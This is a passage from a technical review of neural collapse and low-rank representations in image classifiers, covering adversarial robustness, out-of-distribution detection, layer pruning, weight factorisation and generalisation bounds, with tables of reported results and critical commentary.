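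Random noise of the same typical size as the attack hardly changed the measures of collapse. A linear score shows why their effects differ so much. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in an image, with weights of equal size $a$. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they shift the score by about $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \times a$, or $1.7a$. An attacker chooses the signs of the changes so that their effects add up, which shifts the score by $3072 \times 8/255 \times a$, or $96a$.

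Measured from the global mean, most of the attacked images lay in nearly the same direction as the mean of a wrong class. The attack only pushes an image away from its correct label, so it could have left the images between classes. Su and colleagues also used attacks that pushed each class's images towards the next class, and the last class's towards the first. Every attack succeeded, and the means of the attacked classes again pointed in evenly spread directions, though their lengths varied and the images were less tightly clustered.

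In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images, which are regenerated as its weights change. Su and colleagues found that the clean and attacked training images both collapse to the same arrangement, with the attacked images more spread out. But collapse is not necessary for robustness. TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version, also produces robust networks, yet these were about ten times less collapsed by the same measures, and their class means never approached the symmetrical arrangement. In adversarially trained networks, the collapse also did not extend to new images, which were even further from collapse than in ordinary networks.

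The attacks affected earlier layers less. Su and colleagues built nearest-mean classifiers from the early layers of ordinary networks, and these labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. But the attacks targeted the network's final output, so an attacker who targeted the early-layer classifiers might fool them much more often.

Later work has drawn different lessons from collapse. *3D-ANC* (2025), on recognising three-dimensional point clouds, tries to resist attacks by making the angles between class centres equal. *CCAR* (2026) argues against that arrangement because it spreads information over all dimensions. It proposes a block structure instead, which should leave regions of near-zero activation that absorb an attack. *CÆNL* (2026), citing Su and colleagues, treats robustness as a separate empirical question from the compactness of clean features. That is the safest reading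 of their results, because ordinary training already produces nearly equal angles, yet attacks still move images' representations across them. A method based on equal angles must therefore also change how the network responds to small changes in its input.

### Low rank across all classes

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, tried to gain robustness by compressing the representations of the whole dataset into a few directions, rather than those of each class separately. During training, they attach a side branch with a matrix $W$ of limited rank and add the penalty

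$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\|W^{\top}(a_i + b) - (a_i + b)\right\|^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $b$ is a learned shift. A matrix of rank 100 can reproduce only vectors that lie in some 100-dimensional subspace, so the penalty pushes the representations towards one. A second term keeps their lengths near one, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations. The branch plays no part in predictions.

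The networks were trained only on clean images. The table shows their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step attacks, at two limits on how much each pixel can change. Direct attacks use the network's own gradients, while transferred attacks use images that Sanyal and colleagues computed to fool an ordinary network.

| Network | Attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | Direct | 31.0 | 4.5 |
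| ResNet50, low-rank | Direct | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| ResNet50, low-rank | Transferred | 56.8 | 20.6 |
| ResNet18, ordinary | Direct | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| ResNet18, low-rank in two layers | Direct | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNet18, low-rank in two layers | Transferred | 62.5 | 25.8 |

The transferred attack undermines ResNet50's apparently strong result. An attacker with full access to the network could use the transferred images too, so a good direct attack should be at least as effective. Here the direct attack is much less effective, and it hardly improves when the limit rises from 8/255 to 20/255. Both are signs of gradient masking. At most 56.8% of the test images can remain correctly classified under both attacks at the smaller limit, and at most 20.6% at the larger one.

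The ResNet18 figures are more believable because the direct attack is the stronger one at 8/255, as expected. The low-rank network still gains 11 points there. Testing with several kinds of attack would be more convincing. *CÆNL* describes one such set, AutoAttack, as a way to depend less on any single attack.

Low rank alone is also not enough to make a network harder to fool. Sanyal and colleagues built a version with a hard bottleneck of the same rank, and it was about as easy to fool as an ordinary network, sometimes easier. They think the bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training, whereas their penalty only adds to the gradients. If so, the benefit depends on how training reaches a low-rank representation, not just on the rank.

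### Rotated, sheared and rescaled images

Unlike an attack, a deformation of an image is not chosen to fool the network. Verma and colleagues trained a PreActResNet34 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and tested it on deformed ones. Zooming in to 60% crops the image to the middle 60% of its width and height, then enlarges the crop to full size. Zooming out shrinks the image and surrounds it with black. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

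| Deformation | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.45 | 79.47 | 81.65 |
| Rotation up to 20° | 52.96 | 55.55 | 60.08 |
| Rotation up to 40° | 33.82 | 37.73 | 42.13 |
| Rotation up to 80° | 24.19 | 26.72 | 29.95 |
| Shearing up to 28.6° | 55.92 | 58.16 | 62.85 |
| Shearing up to 57.3° | 35.66 | 39.34 | 44.27 |
| Shearing up to 143.2° | 17.55 | 21.66 | 23.56 |
| Zoom in, 80% | 47.95 | 52.18 | 52.70 |
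| Zoom in, 60% | 12.68 | 13.75 | 11.49 |
| Zoom in, 40% | 4.97 | 4.47 | 4.17 |
| Zoom in, 20% | 2.43 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Zoom out, 120% | 43.18 | 60.02 | 63.59 |
| Zoom out, 140% | 19.34 | 41.81 | 45.29 |
| Zoom out, 180% | 7.98 | 18.11 | 15.68 |

Manifold Mixup improved accuracy under every rotation and shearing tested, but part of that gain was not due to robustness, because its accuracy was already 5.2 points higher on undeformed images. With rotations of up to 20°, the baseline kept 69% of its original accuracy and Manifold Mixup kept 74%, so the gain in robustness was modest.

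Manifold Mixup did worse than the baseline at all three of the stronger zoom-in settings, although the paper describes its improvement as consistent. The differences there are small, and no network did well. The largest gains came from zooming out, where input mixup achieved more than 80% of Manifold Mixup's improvement at 120% and 140% and did better than it at 180%. Flattening is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these gains.

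When Sanyal and colleagues added strong random noise to about 40% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, the low-rank penalty raised a ResNet18's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% and a ResNet50's from 69.7% to 75.1%. With noise on every pixel, all the networks scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. None of these tests changes an image's background, which is the kind of change the MCR² network failed to handle on Waterbirds.

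### Why tight clusters expose outsiders

A classifier always picks one of its classes, even for an image that belongs to none of them. A detector tries to catch such images by computing a score that should be higher for familiar classes, then rejecting every image below a threshold. Harun and colleagues use the energy-based score

$$S = \ln \sum_c e^{z_c},$$

where $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. They set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, and the detection error is the percentage of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. A random score would have an error of about 95%.

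In the earlier example of cats, dogs and ships, an image at the cat mean has class scores of 6, −3 and −3, so $S$ is 6.0. An outsider at the global mean has three scores of zero and an $S$ of 1.1, and another at (3, 2, 1) has an $S$ of 3.05. If familiar images cluster tightly around their means, the threshold can be close to 6 and reject both outsiders. If the clusters are loose and more than 5% of familiar images have an $S$ below 3, the threshold must also be below 3, and the outsider at (3, 2, 1) is accepted.

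This works only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs far from the class means. The extended network that Hui and colleagues describe maps every image to one of $k$ points, so it could not detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Collapse in one layer, variety in another

Tight clusters help a network detect unfamiliar inputs but, as Kornblith and colleagues found, tend to harm transfer. Harun and colleagues therefore use different layers for the two tasks. They use an encoder's representation for transfer, and the layers after it, a two-layer projector and the final classifier, for detection and ordinary classification.

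To resist collapse in the encoder, they add the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ln \min_{i \neq n} \|\bar{z}_n - \bar{z}_i\|,$$

where $\bar{z}_n$ is the encoder's representation of image $n$, rescaled to length one, and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The loss grows without limit as an image approaches its nearest neighbour, so it keeps the members of a class apart. They also replace batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in a batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone.

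To encourage collapse in the projector, the method keeps the projector's weights fixed in a simplex arrangement and rescales its output to length one. It also uses label smoothing, which strengthens collapse in the later layers.

The networks were trained on ImageNet-100, and the errors below are average percentages over eight other datasets. A lower NC1 means more collapse. In the last two rows, the final classifier also has fixed simplex weights instead of the learned weights used in the other rows.

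| Network | Layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 63.53 | 83.16 |
| VGG17, fixed classifier | Encoder | 3.794 | 57.42 | 90.59 |
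| VGG17, fixed classifier | Projector | 0.088 | 84.37 | 69.49 |

In every network, the more collapsed layer is better at detection and worse at transfer. Across the layers of a VGG17, more collapse also correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60). But later layers differ from earlier ones in more than their collapse, and when versions of the same layer are compared, NC1 is a poor guide to which design will work best. Fixing the classifier made the VGG17's projector more collapsed, but its detection error rose from 65.10% to 69.49%. It also made the encoder less collapsed, but transfer error rose from 41.85% to 57.42%. A projector with one layer instead of two had nearly the same NC1 (0.375) but a detection error of 87.37%.

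The next table compares the complete method with plain networks. It uses the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection.

| Network | Version | Classification error | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Plain | 12.18 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17 | Harun and colleagues | 12.62 | 41.85 | 65.10 |
| ResNet18 | Plain | 15.38 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
| ResNet18 | Harun and colleagues | 16.14 | 47.72 | 69.70 |
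| ViT-Tiny | Plain | 31.78 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
| ViT-Tiny | Harun and colleagues | 32.04 | 52.63 | 83.16 |

Detection improves in all three networks, though ordinary accuracy falls slightly. The plain VGG17 and ResNet18 did no better than a random score, so they are easy to beat. Transfer improves clearly only in the VGG17, where the normalisation matters more than the loss that spreads out the encoder. The transfer error was 44.56% without that loss but 51.96% with batch normalisation, which is worse than in the plain network.

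Some of the images meant to be unfamiliar also resemble the training classes. ImageNet-100 and the pets dataset both include Chihuahuas and boxers, and the VGG17's detection error on the pets dataset was 76.32%. Its error on photographs of aircraft was 99.04%, possibly because one of the training classes is "wing". These cases raise the average error and make the detector look worse than it is.

### Distance to every class

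The detector of Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, uses the arrangement of the classes more directly and requires no retraining. Earlier detectors measured how far an image is from the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon noticed that a familiar image is usually close to one mean and far from all the others, whereas an outsider's distances are more alike. They therefore add the variance of the distances to the score:

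$$S = -\min_c d_c + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c(d_c).$$

Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, which gives more weight to directions in which classes vary little. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the influence of the variance. The detector first rescales every representation to length one.

Plain squared distances illustrate the idea. An image at the cat mean has squared distances of 0, 18 and 18 from the three means, with a variance of 72. For the outsider at (3, 2, 1), they are 2, 8 and 14, with a variance of 24. At the global mean all three are 6, so the variance is zero. In general, if $C$ classes have collapsed completely and their means are a distance $K$ apart, the variance for a familiar image is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance stays close to this value when the classes are compact but not fully collapsed.

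The variance cannot replace the nearest distance. An outsider 3 units from the cat mean along the direction (1, 1, 1) has distances of 9, 27 and 27, and the variance is still 72. On ImageNet, using the variance alone gave a detection error of 88.90%. The table shows the errors with and without the variance, in per cent, averaged over several sets of outsiders.

| Familiar classes | Energy score | Nearest distance | Nearest distance and variance |
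|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.78 | 49.64 | 45.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.26 | 70.33 | 68.03 |
| ImageNet | 70.24 | 47.42 | 44.74 |

The variance helps in all three cases, but by only 2 to 4 points. On ImageNet, choosing between the energy score and a distance makes a far larger difference for the same networks. Harun and colleagues used only the energy score, so their plain networks might have done better with another detector. The error also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. On ImageNet, the combined score had an error of 16.12% for nature photographs from iNaturalist and 75.87% for SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the familiar ones.

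One comparison fits Kim and Yoon's explanation, although they did not change how collapsed their networks were. The symmetrical arrangement of ImageNet's 1,000 class means needs 999 dimensions. The variance raised the probability that a familiar image outscores an unfamiliar one. The gain was about 1.2 percentage points in a ResNet-50 and a Swin-B transformer, which have enough dimensions, but 0.3 points in a ViT-B, which has only 768.

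## Compressed representations and smaller networks

Compressing each class's representation changes a network's activations but not its number of weights. A ResNet10 for CIFAR-100 has about 4.9 million weights before and after training, however tightly its classes have collapsed. Making the network smaller requires removing weights, and compression can suggest which ones to remove. If the classes are already well separated at a middle layer, the later layers may be unnecessary. If the activations entering a layer occupy only a few directions, that layer may work as well with far fewer weights.

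### Effective depth

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule misclassifies at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples. They trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the rule labelled almost all training images correctly from the eighth layer on. Making the network deeper hardly changed its effective depth.

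Effective depth also depends on how hard the labels are to fit. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a ten-layer network trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 when all labels were correct and 10 when 2% of them were random. The last hidden layer separated the classes perfectly in both cases, so the difference was visible only in earlier layers.

Even if a network's early layers already separate the training images, its later layers may still help it classify new ones. But in another set of CIFAR-10 networks, going from 16 to 20 layers lowered the test error only from 26.59% to 26.48%.

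### Removing layers during training

Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, cut off the later layers partway through training:

1. After each epoch, they compute the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at every layer, using 5% of the training images.
2. They compare each layer's ratio with its value after the first epoch. If it has risen, they count the layer as a feature extractor, and if it has fallen, as part of the classifier.
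3. Once these labels have stayed the same for 15 epochs, they remove the classifier layers, attach a new linear layer and continue training.

The cut came after 8% to 52% of the planned epochs and removed 35% to 94% of the parameters. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters removed | Full accuracy | Accuracy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
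| ResNet10 | CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 87.40% | 86.05% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 88.79% | 88.89% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 62.51% | 63.70% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 57.34% | 58.17% |
| ResNet10 | Birds (CUB) | 74.4% | 36.02% | 25.04% |
| ResNet18 | Birds (CUB) | 41.9% | 48.70% | 49.17% |

In 19 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy rose or fell by less than 0.3 points. The clear failure was ResNet10 on birds, which lost 11 points. Sciandra and colleagues suggest that the shortened network had too little capacity for 200 similar species. However, a pruning method that removed 70% of the parameters from throughout the same network kept its accuracy at 36.51%. The drop therefore seems to come from losing the last layers rather than from having fewer parameters.

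It is less clear that compression caused the successes. Many of the shortened networks also did well when Sciandra and colleagues trained them from scratch, so some of the original networks were probably larger than the task required. The variance ratio is useful for choosing where to cut, but the cut may work even if no collapse has happened. The full networks were also much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than Verma and colleagues' baseline of similar size, and a better-trained network might rely more on its last layers.

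Imposing the geometry of neural collapse after the cut, by fixing the new layer's weights in a simplex arrangement, did not help. The ResNet10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 42.69%.

Removing parameters also reduces computation by a smaller proportion. The same ResNet10 lost 71.7% of its parameters, but total training computation fell by only 20.7%, because the full network had to run until the cut and the remaining early layers process larger images.

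### From few directions to low-rank weights

The other way to shrink a network is to keep every layer but store its weights using fewer numbers. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a matrix $W$ of 262,144 weights. If $W$ has rank 10, it is the product of a 512 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 512 matrix, which together have 10,240 entries, 96% fewer than $W$.

If all the inputs to the layer lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, $W$ can be replaced by a matrix of rank at most 10 without changing the outputs. The new matrix agrees with $W$ on that subspace and maps everything perpendicular to it to zero. The rank needed therefore depends on how many dimensions all the classes span together. Ten fully collapsed classes span at most ten, while ten classes with a dozen separate dimensions each, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments, span about 120, so the rank can be reduced less.

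Training with weight decay can produce low-rank weights by itself. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove this for points where training has come to rest. At such a point, the pull of weight decay towards zero exactly balances the gradient of the loss, so $\lambda W = -\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The argument then has three steps:

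1. The gradient from a single example is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1. The row contains the layer's inputs, and the column shows how the loss responds to its outputs.
2. If an earlier layer maps every example of a class to the same point, all of them contribute the same rank-1 matrix. With $K$ classes, the total gradient has rank at most $K$, and so does $W$.
3. If the collapse is incomplete, one can replace each example by its class mean and estimate the error. The first-order errors cancel, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The remaining error is at most proportional to the within-class variance.

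The result is

$$\text{distance from } W \text{ to the nearest matrix of rank at most } K \;\leq\; \frac{M}{\lambda}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the within-class variance at an earlier layer and $M$ measures how sharply the gradient bends as the representation changes. If $M$ stays the same, halving every example's distance from its class mean divides the bound by four, while halving the weight decay doubles it.

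$M$ may be large in a real network, and training rarely converges fully in practice. Zangrando and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with ten clusters, one per class. When the clusters were tight enough, every weight matrix in a four-layer network had a rank of essentially ten. These inputs were already clustered before they reached the network, so they were much easier to classify than photographs. The theorem also applies to any network that meets its conditions, even if it is inaccurate on new examples.

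### Factorising a trained network

In *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization*, Zerihun (2025) took a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and replaced each weight matrix in its attention and fully connected layers with a product of two smaller ones. Zerihun then trained the new network to imitate the original's activations and outputs. At rank 32, the new network had about eleven times fewer parameters and reached 69.46% accuracy, compared with 73.35% for the original. Ranks between about 16 and 34 gave 85% to 95% of the original accuracy.

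These figures come from a single run. The smaller network's accuracy also depended heavily on how it was trained. It reached 69.57% when it imitated both the larger network's activations and its outputs, but between 56.91% and 61.24% with standard versions of distillation, which train a small network on a larger one's predictions. The experiment shows that low-rank weights can preserve most of a network's accuracy, but it does not link this to class compression because Zerihun did not measure how compressed the class representations were.

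### Four classes in a plane

Weight decay can favour representations that use even fewer directions than full neural collapse does. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) showed this in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, using a simplified model of a network's last $L$ layers. In this model, training can set the representations entering those layers freely, and weight decay applies to them as well as to the weights.

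The reason is easiest to see without activation functions, when the class scores are the product of $m = L + 1$ matrices, namely the weights of $L$ layers and the free representations. Suppose the product must have a singular value $s$ in some direction. The total squared norm of the matrices is smallest when each has a singular value of $s^{1/m}$ for that direction, which adds $s^{2/m}$ to its squared norm. As $m$ grows, $s^{2/m}$ approaches 1 whatever the size of $s$. In a deep network, weight decay therefore penalises strong and weak directions almost equally.

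If a network has four classes, cats, dogs, ships and trucks, their means form a tetrahedron under full neural collapse, which needs three directions. A cat can then have scores of (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4), a lead of 1 over every other class. The proof in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) uses an alternative that puts the classes in opposite pairs. Cats are opposite dogs on one axis and ships are opposite trucks on another, so the four means form a square in a plane. A cat now has scores of (1, −1, 0, 0), a lead of 2 over dogs and 1 over ships and trucks.

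With one example per class, the score matrix has singular values (1, 1, 1) for the tetrahedron and (2, 2) for the square. The squared norm of each matrix is therefore 3 for the tetrahedron and $2 \times 2^{2/m}$ for the square.

| Layers $L$ | Tetrahedron, three directions | Square, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.30 |

With three or more layers, the square has a smaller penalty than the tetrahedron and its leads are at least as large, so its total loss is lower. This agrees with Garrod and Keating's theorem for cross-entropy, which shows that full collapse is not the best solution for four or more classes with at least three layers, or for six or more classes with two layers.

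In a model with squared error and rectifier units, Súkeník and colleagues prove that it remains optimal for every member of a class to be at the same point in the last hidden layer, as in neural collapse. Their results conflict with neural collapse only over the symmetrical arrangement of the class means. For ten classes, they construct a better solution with five directions in the middle layers, where each class activates a different pair out of five groups of units. Members of a class still share a single point in this solution.

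They found the same tendency in real networks, each a ResNet20 followed by five fully connected layers. In the third of these layers, the class means had a rank of 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, compared with 10 under their definition of full collapse. The weight decay was 0.08 and 0.04, far above the 0.0005 that Sciandra and colleagues used for their ResNets.

### Why full collapse still appears

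Garrod and Keating offer two reasons why ordinary training often reaches full collapse anyway. When weight decay is weak, some fully collapsed solutions are resting points where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. They also suggest, as a heuristic, that full collapse may be easier to find in wide layers because the set of weights that produce it has more dimensions than the set for any lower-rank solution.

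In a follow-up, *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) show that depth favours low rank even without weight decay. If $L + 1$ matrices each have norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values, and their directions are aligned, their product has norm $r^{-L/2}$. For four classes and three layers, this norm is 1.8 times as large for the square ($r = 2$) as for the tetrahedron ($r = 3$). The square can therefore reach larger scores, and so a lower loss, with weights of the same size. In very wide networks, however, random starting weights make all the directions grow at nearly the same rate, which steers early training towards full collapse.

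The lower loss doesn't make the square a better classifier. Relative to the overall size of the scores, a class's smallest lead is 0.35 in the square and 0.58 in the tetrahedron. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, Garrod and colleagues found that lower effective rank went with worse generalisation, with some exceptions. The networks also differed in depth and width, so rank may not be the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that losing directions always helps, because these networks lost directions that separate the classes.

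### What low rank does to generalisation bounds

Low-rank weights can nevertheless tighten theoretical bounds on generalisation. These bounds usually grow with the variety of functions a network could represent. In the simplest ones, the gap between test and training error is at most roughly $\sqrt{P/n}$ for $P$ parameters and $n$ training examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 50,000 examples, this value for the 512 × 512 matrix alone is 2.29 at full rank and 0.45 at rank 10.

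*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) connects this to the size of the weights. For a network without activation functions, its bound increasingly resembles a parameter count based on rank as depth grows, because the average squared norm of the layers approaches the rank of the linear map they jointly compute. For example, if that map has rank 2, with singular values 10 and 1, the smallest possible average is 11 with two layers, 2.6 with ten and 2.05 with a hundred.

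A tighter bound doesn't show that low rank made a network more accurate, since a network can have a small generalisation gap and still be inaccurate. For example, removing three-quarters of the parameters from Sciandra and colleagues' ResNet10 would tighten any bound based on parameter count, but the network's accuracy on birds fell from 36% to 25%.

Many bounds are also too loose to track changes in accuracy. Galanti and colleagues computed several of these bounds for networks trained on MNIST. As depth increased from 10 to 15 layers, the tightest of the older bounds rose from about 3,900 to 15,400, while the test error barely changed, from 0.75% to 0.74%.

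Their own bound uses effective depth instead. Suppose a network trained on one half of the data mislabels a share $p$ of the other half. The network then fits a dataset in which that share of the second half has wrong labels. If fitting a dataset with the same share of random wrong labels in the second half requires more layers than the network's effective depth, the network's error is probably below $p$. This gave an error bound of 10% on MNIST and 66% for a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. The actual errors were 0.75% and 26.6%, respectively.

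Those figures are far more informative, but they rely on the network's mistakes being spread evenly over images and labels, whereas real networks confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. Researchers also cannot search all possible weights for the shallowest network that fits the corrupted labels. If they estimate its depth from trained networks, they may overestimate it, which makes the bound look better than it is. Labels that are easy to learn could also produce both low effective depth and high accuracy, so the low depth may not cause the accuracy.
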